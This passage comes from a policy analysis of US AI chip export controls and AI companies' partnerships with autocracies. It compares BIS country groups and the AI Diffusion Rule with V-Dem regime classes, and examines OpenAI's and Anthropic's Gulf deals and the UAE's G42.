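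Withholding chips looks feasible, at least for a while. Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing the best chips in quantity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats compute as the critical bottleneck. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026. Amodei doubts that denial could work for more than a few years, because after that China will build its own chips. In the meantime, a company can get around the controls by renting chips abroad or by training its own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation).

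The United States has also withheld models. On June 12, 2026, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Until the government lifted the controls on June 30, neither a hospital in Germany nor a laboratory in Beijing had access. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government can evidently cut off access at once, but the Anthropic episode gives little reason to think it can do so selectively.

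The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build AI infrastructure for the whole world, and that a coalition should pool its members' land, electricity, capital and supply chains. The Gulf monarchies have ample energy and capital, so a coalition that needs both will be tempted to make exceptions for them.

### The four questions

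Someone who wants to restrict a state's access to AI because it is an autocracy is usually worried about at least one of four things:

- Repression at home: will the government use AI to watch, censor or punish its own people?
- Leaks to rivals: will chips, remote access or the models themselves reach a country that the supplier meant to exclude?
- Kept commitments: will the state honour its side of the deal after the hardware has arrived, even if its government or its interests change?
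- Accountability for misuse: if officials misuse AI, can courts, legislators, journalists or voters find out and make them stop?

Regime type is most directly related to accountability, because the indices used to classify regimes measure much of what makes a government accountable. V-Dem, for example, gives a country a lower score if its press is not free or its voters cannot remove their rulers. Regime type is also plausibly linked to repression, but how well it predicts AI surveillance is an empirical question.

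The link between regime type and leaks is much less clear. Smuggling depends on customs inspections, shell companies and the number of private data centres, which vary widely among democracies and among autocracies. V-Dem classifies Malaysia as a democracy, for example, but BIS considers it a diversion risk. An autocracy with a few state-controlled sites might be easier to police, provided its rulers want to prevent leaks. If they prefer to help China, nobody inside the country is likely to report it.

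Democracies may be more or less reliable than autocracies at keeping commitments. Democracies tend to have courts that can hold a government to a contract, but their voters can replace that government with one that never agreed to the deal. A monarch may keep the same policy through decades in power, but he may also drop it overnight, and no parliament can stop him.

A state can therefore do well on one question and badly on another. Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026, which is strong evidence of accountability. It was also a risk for any company with a long-term agreement signed by his ministers, because the agreement now depended on his opponents. Going by its Freedom House scores, India does better on electoral accountability than on repression. The UAE does badly on both under any rating. Its move to Country Group A:5 suggests that Washington is more comfortable with it on leaks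 and commitments, but the remaining licence requirement for AI chips shows that this confidence is limited.

Commitments can also fail on the supplier's side. An American government decision cut off foreign customers of Anthropic from its best models for more than two weeks in June 2026. The United States is a democracy under all three main indices, but a foreign ministry deciding whose AI to depend on would be foolish to ignore that episode.

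### OpenAI and the UAE

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and offer localised versions of ChatGPT. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI (2025) defines as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. It gives three examples: users can decide for themselves how to use and steer AI, governments cannot use it "to amass control", and companies compete in a free market.

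The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and calls the wider programme "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI justified the deal by saying it would help an American ally access AI responsibly and securely, bring Emirati investment into American data centres, and make ChatGPT available across the UAE. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the programme at a conference in Malaysia, arguing that it would help countries determine their own future in AI when most could not afford to build a competitor themselves (Fortune, 2025).

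OpenAI's definition concerns how people and governments use AI, so a partner does not strictly have to be a democracy, and the choice of the UAE is less contradictory than it first appears. But the second example, preventing a government from using AI to amass control, is hard to satisfy in a country without competitive elections or a free press, where OpenAI would have to stop the government itself if nobody inside the country could.

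OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) bars the use of the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance in all deployments, including those for governments. If local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the user must be told what kind of information is missing and why. These protections are useful for people who use ChatGPT, but they do not cover other companies' models, which a host government could run on chips it controls.

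In July 2026 OpenAI published a more careful position on military, intelligence and police work. It accepts that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and says that alliance with the United States should not decide the matter by itself. OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, individual and human rights, oversight, the strength of the legal framework, and the specific risks of the proposed deployment. The position covers repression and accountability well, but it addresses leaks and broken commitments only indirectly, through the risks of a deployment and OpenAI's right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership. That right is more effective when OpenAI runs the model and can cut off a customer's access than it is once the chips are in Abu Dhabi.

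The countries OpenAI has announced so far as partners for its most sensitive tools are all democracies. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions as partners in cyberdefence, and mentions similar work with the United Kingdom. OpenAI seems to apply a stricter standard to advanced cyber tools than to data centres, which would make sense if it thinks the tools are more dangerous. But the list covers only the first month of the programme, so the pattern may not last.

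### Anthropic's investors and customers

Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a memo that *Wired* obtained that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. His main reason, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

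He proposed keeping the investments "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" so that the investors would not gain leverage over the company. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* reports that he did not think this was foolproof, because the prospect of future investment could still give them influence.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and invested again in February and May 2026, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service. Both 2026 rounds also included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic is not unusual among its competitors in having a Gulf investor.

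The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts these investments with the company's May 2026 policy paper, which argues that democracies must lead in AI but does not mention the company's Emirati shareholder. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that Abu Dhabi, like China, uses AI surveillance extensively. He thinks the shareholding suggests that Anthropic's arguments reflect "a cynical policy position" more than sincere opposition to authoritarian governments. Anthropic declined to comment. In the memo, Amodei had predicted the accusation of hypocrisy and dismissed it as a communications problem.

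The critics are right that the policy changed because the company wanted the money, as the memo shows, but that alone does not make the investments dangerous. Even The Intercept thinks MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. A small shareholding does not let a government run a model without the company's consent, or give it any chips to pass on. Amodei identified a more serious risk, that Anthropic will come to depend on its investors and hesitate to offend them. Qatar's fund invested three times in about nine months, so future rounds were a consideration from the start.

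Anthropic's rules for customers are much stricter, but they target a different set of states. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) appeared on September 4, 2025, the day after Bloomberg reported on the Qatari fund's stake in Anthropic (*Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI*, 2025). It bars companies subject to control from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese technology group could therefore no longer use Claude, even if all its employees lived in Singapore.

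Anthropic's two main reasons for the rule are that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese companies could use distillation to improve their own models. The first reason seems to apply just as well to a company that Abu Dhabi's rulers control. Yet The Intercept found internet records indicating that MGX and G42 had set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. If so, the rule separates America's adversaries from everyone else, and calling it a rule about authoritarianism is misleading.

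ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article, criticizes the company for holding its beliefs about China with religious certainty and refusing to consider contrary evidence, which is almost the opposite of Tokson's complaint. The two criticisms are compatible, because Anthropic has been rigid about China and flexible about the Gulf. This fits Amodei's ranking of threats reasonably well, but it fits the company's public language about democracies and authoritarian regimes much less well.

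### Whether refusal pushes states towards China

The engagement argument assumes that states like the UAE and Saudi Arabia will get AI from someone. If they buy from American companies, the United States can set conditions, see something of how they use the chips, and threaten to cut off future supplies. If it refuses to sell, they will turn to China, and Washington will lose the business and the influence. OpenAI defends its country programme as a way to counter Chinese influence. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) points out that foreign expansion is also key to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off. Amodei accepts part of the argument, that data centres in less democratic countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them.

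Much depends on whether China could supply these states. If Huawei has only 4% of Nvidia's compute capacity, and Chinese developers want those chips themselves, China is unlikely to be able to fill a one-gigawatt data centre in the Gulf soon. It is therefore difficult to claim both that America can withhold compute and that its customers will simply go elsewhere. The two claims become easier to reconcile as China makes more chips. The threat to switch is also more credible for models than for chips, because Chinese companies publish some of their models for anyone to download.

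Engagement is weaker still as a plan for making these states more democratic. Amodei recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, and it did not. He has also objected to treating AI as a trade good whose spread automatically benefits America. In his harshest comparison, he likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings, but this should not be read as a judgment on the Gulf.

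The two sides are closer on the Gulf than they sound, because both would trade access for good conduct and disagree mostly about which should come first. Amodei's coalition would require a state to meet its standards before joining, while the companies building in Abu Dhabi are supplying a partner whose political system falls short of those standards. Granting access first relies on the supplier's leverage after delivery. Because AI chips age quickly, the United States would keep some of that leverage by controlling the next generation, but it could not undo whatever the host had done with earlier chips.

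## What United States chip rules and partnerships have sorted countries by

Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and admit other states later. American officials have never written a chip rule that way, and none of their licensing criteria mentions elections. Regime type could still matter indirectly if officials tend to favour democracies and restrict autocracies. Comparing their lists with V-Dem's regime classes shows how far they have done so.

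### October 2023: licensing beyond China

BIS first required licences for AI chips going to China in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to every country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered most of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as countries such as Vietnam and Moldova.

The requirement applies to chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, which is under a third of an H100's 15,832. It also applies to some weaker chips with high processing performance for their area. BIS added this density test so that buyers could not avoid the threshold by combining a larger number of smaller chips (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023).

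BIS said it added the new countries because Chinese companies were getting around the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It wanted to close off third countries as a channel, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. BIS would generally refuse applications for D:5 destinations, or for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, but it did not treat the new countries as adversaries and would generally approve applications for destinations outside D:5. For a Saudi buyer, the licence requirement therefore mainly gave Washington a chance to review the deal first.

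BIS mentioned surveillance only as something China might use the chips for. Nothing in its reasons for extending the rule suggests that it considered whether the Saudi or Emirati governments might use them for surveillance too.

A government's conduct at home does indirectly affect whether its country is in group D:5. BIS takes that group from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and some of those embargoes were responses to repression. The United States imposed its embargo on China, for example, after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

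The list of restricted destinations fits the binary label better than this history suggests. By BIS's current table, 44 countries are in D:1, D:4 or D:5 without also being in A:5 or A:6. V-Dem classes nearly all of them as autocracies, and Moldova is one of the few exceptions. But about half of the world's autocracies are not on the list. An exporter does not need a destination licence to send AI chips to Rwanda or Uganda, which V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies. The pattern probably comes from the groups' origins. D:1 consists largely of communist and formerly communist states, and D:4 largely of Middle Eastern countries where Washington worried about missiles. Most of those states happen to be autocracies, so officials could produce a mostly autocratic list without using regime type as a criterion.

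### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to shipments anywhere in the world, then relaxed it by different amounts for three tiers of countries.

The top tier was the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence, but they had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent those companies enough compute to train a frontier model. The bottom tier was group D:5 and Macau, where BIS would normally refuse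 a licence.

Everyone else was in the middle. BIS set its limits there in units of total processing performance, which are easier to grasp as numbers of H100s:

- A buyer could import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, as long as the exporter notified BIS.
- Above that, each country had a cap of 790 million units for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and deny them beyond it. It could double the cap for a government that gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.
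- A company that passed a security review could become a "national validated end user". Its own limit in each country would start at 633 million units (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and reach 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's cap.
- A company with its headquarters in the top tier could become a "universal validated end user" and build data centres in any country outside the bottom tier under a single authorisation. It could put no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

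BIS set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the chip cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose that a company wanted 60,000 H100s for a single data centre in early 2025:

60,000 × 15,832 = 949,920,000

A German company in Frankfurt could have bought the chips without a licence once it had filed its certification. The same order from a Polish company in Warsaw would have exceeded Poland's entire three-year cap by about 160 million units, or 10,100 chips, even if nobody else in the country had bought any. The Polish company could have asked its government to negotiate a doubled cap, which would have left fewer than 40,000 chips for all other licensed buyers in Poland. It could also have applied for validated status,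 but the limit for the second quarter of 2025, 949.5 million units, was 27 chips short of the full order, so it would have had to wait until the third quarter to receive all of them.

Under universal status, an American cloud company with a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in Warsaw and the same number in Riyadh. The three-tier scheme gave Poland, an EU democracy, the same default cap as Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. BIS also applied that cap to the UAE, India and Hungary.

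BIS said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and because their business environments would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Democracies may find it easier to share interests with Washington, but a friendly monarchy could meet the second criterion as written. In its introduction to the rule, BIS quotes a Biden memorandum warning that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide", but it did not turn that warning into a criterion.

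### The case for the tiers, and the excluded democracies

BIS argued that sending advanced chips or models abroad always creates some risk of theft or diversion, even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. With a worldwide licence requirement, it could see where the chips were. The caps would hardly affect ordinary buyers, because 1,700 H100s a year is plenty for most universities and companies. The rule also put no new limits on using American models over the internet. This is a reasonable case for some worldwide system, particularly because BIS had evidence that Chinese companies were buying through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

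It does much less to justify where BIS drew the line. Poland is a member of NATO and the EU, V-Dem classes it as a democracy, and it had already held BIS's trusted A:5 status for years. When BIS sets out its two tests for the top tier, it does not say which one Poland failed. As soon as the rule came out, the European Commission objected that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also divided the EU's single market. A French company could have bought chips freely but would have needed BIS's permission to transfer them to a Polish one.

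Switzerland had a similar grievance. BIS left it out of the top tier but included Ireland, which is also a neutral European democracy, belongs to the same export control regimes, and is not an American ally either. Neutrality therefore cannot explain the difference. BIS may have had intelligence about diversion through particular countries that it did not want to publish, but without a published reason, the Swiss could not know what they would need to change.

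*The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reports that industry, allies and experts also strongly criticized the rule, partly for its vague language. American chip companies, which stood to lose sales, objected that it would harm the country's competitiveness.

### The rescission and current enforcement

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. Exporters would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the earlier controls on China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries stayed in place.

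BIS made the announcement in a press release but did not remove the rule from the regulations, where the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still found the text a year later. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which meant that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. Another law firm, Pillsbury, takes this to mean that the Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect. BIS has told exporters it will not enforce the caps, so they can ignore them for now, but a later administration could probably revive the caps without writing a new rule.

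BIS enforces rules close to those of October 2023, both for destinations and for buyers with a parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau, under guidance from May 2025 and May 2026 summarised in the Federal Register. It has since made exceptions, such as still requiring licences for the UAE despite the country's new A:5 status.

The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the same order of 60,000 H100s from a local private buyer with no Chinese parent company and no Chinese tenants.

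| Destination | V-Dem class | October 2023 rule | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Enforced now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Electoral democracy | No licence | Over the country cap | No licence |
| Budapest | Electoral autocracy | No licence | Over the country cap | No licence |
| New Delhi | Electoral autocracy | No licence | Over the country cap | No licence |
| Riyadh | Closed autocracy | Licence, normally approved | Over the country cap | Licence |
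| Abu Dhabi | Closed autocracy | Licence, normally approved | Over the country cap | Licence, unless BIS has approved the recipients by name |

Among these five cities, BIS requires licences for those in closed autocracies and not for those in electoral ones, but this pattern does not hold for every country. Eswatini is an absolute monarchy and a closed autocracy, but it is in none of the D groups. Pakistan, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, is in D:4.

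The United States has loosened its chip rules even for China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200, an upgraded H100, to Chinese customers. At about the same time, the president imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. China's political system had not changed, so regime type cannot explain the new policy.

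### Democracy, alliances and the control regimes

The next table tests whether democracy was necessary or sufficient for favoured status by checking whether any autocracy had that status and whether any democracy lacked it. It covers the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and group A:5 as it stood when BIS issued that rule in January 2025. It uses V-Dem's ratings for 2024 and leaves out the United States.

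A defence treaty with the United States and membership of the four international export control regimes recorded in Group A are worth testing as explanations alongside democracy. Defence treaties here are NATO and the treaties covering Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand. The 1947 Rio Treaty is excluded because it would add much of Latin America, which has few of the same military ties.

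| Group of countries | Number | In the top tier | In A:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies, liberal or electoral | 87 | 18 (21%) | 34 (39%) |
| Electoral autocracies | 56 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Closed autocracies | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Treaty allies | 36 | 15 (42%) | 31 (86%) |
| Members of all four control regimes | 30 | 17 (57%) | 29 (97%) |
| Members of at least three | 42 | 17 (40%) | 37 (88%) |
| All favoured countries | | 18 | 37 |

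Every partner in the top tier was a democracy, so democracy looks necessary in practice, but it was far from sufficient, since about four in five democracies were outside the tier. Liberal democracy, V-Dem's highest class, does not explain the selection much better. BIS left out Switzerland, Estonia and Czechia, which were all liberal democracies, and included South Korea, which V-Dem had just moved down to electoral democracy.

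The bottom tier of the Diffusion Rule contained no democracies, so the binary label of democracy or autocracy works well at both ends. It does not separate countries in the middle tier, where 69 democracies and roughly as many autocracies had the same default cap.

It is also doubtful that BIS kept autocracies out of the top tier for being autocracies. Seventeen of the 18 partners belonged to all four control regimes. Suppose that BIS had simply drawn 17 names at random from the 30 countries that do. Hungary and Türkiye, the two established electoral autocracies among them, would both have missed out with a probability of:

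(13/30) × (12/29) ≈ 0.18

This outcome would happen by chance nearly one time in five, so it is weak evidence that BIS chose countries for being democracies. BIS also left out ten democracies from the same 30, including Austria, Portugal and Poland, so it was evidently using some other criterion.

Group A:5 is a clearer case because it included autocracies. Hungary, India and Türkiye, which V-Dem classed as electoral autocracies, were all members before the Diffusion Rule. BIS's table from March 2021 already lists Türkiye in the group. Another 53 countries were democracies but were outside it. Democracy was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for A:5 status, although most members were democracies.

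Membership of the four export control regimes predicts A:5 status best. Of the 30 countries in all four regimes, all but Ukraine were in A:5, and all 37 members of A:5 belonged to at least three. The only other countries in at least three were Ukraine, Malta, Mexico, South Africa and Russia, and BIS gave three of these the less favoured A:6 status. Treaty alliance with the United States is a fairly close second, but it doesn't explain why Austria, India and Switzerland were in A:5 or why the Philippines and Thailand were not.

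Membership in the four export control regimes is a sensible criterion because members have agreed to restrict much the same goods as the United States does, and they need licensing officials and customs checks to do so. This makes membership some evidence that a country can keep chips from being diverted, which is the main purpose of the export rules. The evidence is not conclusive, because members admit new ones by consensus and can block a country for political reasons. Taiwan, for instance, belongs to none of the four because most governments do not recognise it as a state. BIS put it in the top tier anyway, presumably because it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

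The UAE's move into A:5 in July 2026 breaks the pattern. Squire Patton Boggs points out that the country belongs to none of the control regimes, and that BIS made up for this by vetting individual recipients instead of trusting the state as a whole. The firm thinks BIS could use the same model for other countries. If it does, membership of the control regimes will become a poorer guide to which countries get favoured treatment, without making political regime type a better guide.

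### Deals, Pax Silica and the AI exports programme

BIS has not replaced the Diffusion Rule, but a draft from early 2026 would have set licensing levels by the amount of compute a buyer wanted, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. The Commerce Department confirmed that it hoped to make buyers of large quantities invest in American AI infrastructure, as it had in its deals with Middle Eastern governments. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) called the plan "diffusion 2.0". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13.

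Axios also reported that President Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other governments and will probably want to keep some control over how much each country gets. This has the advantage of letting a negotiator ask one government for investment and another for tighter customs checks, whereas a published list gives both the same terms. But nobody outside the talks can tell what standard a country had to meet, and Poland or Switzerland would have even less basis for contesting their treatment than they had under the Diffusion Rule.

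Pax Silica is a looser coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chip factories and data centres. Early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. V-Dem classes four of those nine countries as autocracies: Singapore, India and the two Gulf monarchies.

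Members agree to coordinate their supply chains, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. They do not have to meet any standard of democracy. They all seem to have something the supply chain needs, such as Japan's chipmaking materials, South Korea's memory chips or the Gulf's capital and energy. The declaration is not a treaty, and signing it does not by itself make chips easier to buy. Qatar remains in group D in BIS's table, so exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there.

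Under the American AI exports programme, companies make the first choice of partner. President Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American technology, including chips, data centres, models and applications. In March 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to submit proposals, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The order requires each group to name the countries or regions it wants to sell to. Commerce then decides with other departments which proposals to support, and the exports must still comply with BIS rules.

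The programme's defenders can make the engagement argument described earlier, and add that officials do not have to rank countries in advance. But companies will propose markets that can pay, and a requirement to invest in the United States would favour the same buyers. Ghana, which V-Dem rates as a democracy, would struggle to finance a large data centre at home, let alone a matching one in Texas, while the UAE can afford both.

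## The United Arab Emirates and G42

American export rules usually favour or restrict a country as a whole. For the UAE, a closed autocracy, BIS has instead named the individual companies and government bodies that may receive AI chips without a licence. The most important of these companies is G42. Its chairman is also the country's national security adviser, which makes it hard to judge the company separately from the regime.

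### Who owns and runs G42

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund and has been a go-between with Washington for years. He also chairs MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that holds a stake in Anthropic.

G42's outside shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, a $385 billion Abu Dhabi state fund, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg. When Mubadala took its stake, it handed G42 two of its own companies, the data centre operator Khazna and the cloud and cybersecurity business Injazat, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Core42, which BIS lists separately, is G42's cloud computing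 arm.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, renounced his American citizenship. He previously ran an app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats. The report is partisan, but it cites press investigations for most of its factual claims.

In many data centres, the owner of the chips and the host state have different interests, so each has some reason to expose the other's misconduct. At G42 those interests largely coincide, and the company's chairman is also the Emirati official responsible for national security. An American inspector who suspected that G42 had let a Chinese firm use its chips might therefore need the chairman's help to investigate.

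### Ties to China and Microsoft's terms

G42 built its infrastructure with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and worked with the Beijing Genomics Institute. Washington has blacklisted both Huawei and the institute. American officials once considered adding G42 to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Some of G42's work with Chinese partners was less sensitive, such as a COVID-19 vaccine trial with a state-owned pharmaceutical company.

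The most serious allegation is that G42 provided technology to Huawei that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye summarises a *Financial Times* report of October 2025, in which sources said that American intelligence agencies learned of the transfer in 2022. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that some American missiles reportedly have a much shorter range.

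If the report is accurate, G42 has already leaked technology once to China, the rival that the chip controls target. But the report relies on unnamed sources describing intelligence from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how the company behaves now. A letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes a later *Wall Street Journal* report that described intercepted communications in which China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. This is also weak evidence about G42's conduct, because it suggests what China wanted but not that G42 was willing to help.

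Microsoft made a break with China one of its conditions for investing in G42. It invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, after G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved its computing work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also obtained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and a binding agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, as The Jerusalem Post reports.

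These terms were stricter than an ordinary shareholder would ask for. Their weakness was that Microsoft was now G42's auditor, supplier and part-owner, so it would lose money by reporting a serious breach.

Whether the break was complete is also disputed. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee see the transfer as an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. It removed a direct financial reason for G42 to please Chinese companies, but it left the investments in Abu Dhabi, where a small circle around the ruling family controls much of the capital. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, energy and environment, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that thorough due diligence had been done and that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had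 severed its ties to China.

### The May 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed to build a five-gigawatt AI campus there. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed for the United States and the head of Mubadala signed for the UAE. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI presented as part of its programme to spread democratic AI.

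Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. The campus would take about five years of such imports to fill, at Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt:

500,000 × 5 = 2,500,000 chips, or 5 gigawatts

G42's share over that period would be 500,000 chips, enough for about one gigawatt. American companies would presumably use most of the rest. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025) cites a report that G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Google about their becoming tenants. If the campus turns out this way, Americans will control most of the computing on a site that Emiratis own.

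In a statement quoted by The Cipher Brief, the White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The promise evidently did not satisfy officials, who held up the chips for months. In July 2025 they were still debating whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Middle East Eye. That autumn, BIS issued the first Nvidia licences under the agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of chips (Reuters' *US allows Nvidia to resume some chip sales to UAE, report says* (2025)).

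### The November 2025 approval

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), by analysts critical of the policy, says that Commerce reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

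The allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had wanted. Just Security estimates that it would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, while Soliman's ratio gives 70 megawatts. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. Both estimates are well short of that, so the project also needed chips licensed to other companies or further approvals for G42. Only a first batch had reached G42 by the summer.

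By February 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system to American specifications. Helberg told Congress that this "common operating picture" would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in violation of export rules. He called the system unprecedented and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain coalition. Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to set the standards Washington will use to judge it.

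The US Bureau of Industry and Security normally depends on what data centres choose to report about their customers, so a continuous view of G42's data centres would be a real improvement. But its value depends on whether American officials can check the data against a source G42 doesn't control.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

The rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 did three things, according to its text in the Federal Register.

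BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, where it had been because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Exporters of items controlled for these reasons still need authorisation, but they can now use more licence exceptions. For instance, an American company can take a military-grade drone to a trade show in Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence. BIS also lifted restrictions on Americans' support for Emirati missile and drone programmes.

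Second, BIS added the UAE to A:5. This would normally let exporters use Strategic Trade Authorization for a wide range of buyers in the country. For the UAE, they can use it only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a new list, supplement no. 8.

Third, BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have ended it, so BIS wrote a special provision under which chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list.

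| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | |
| Any other company | No | No | |

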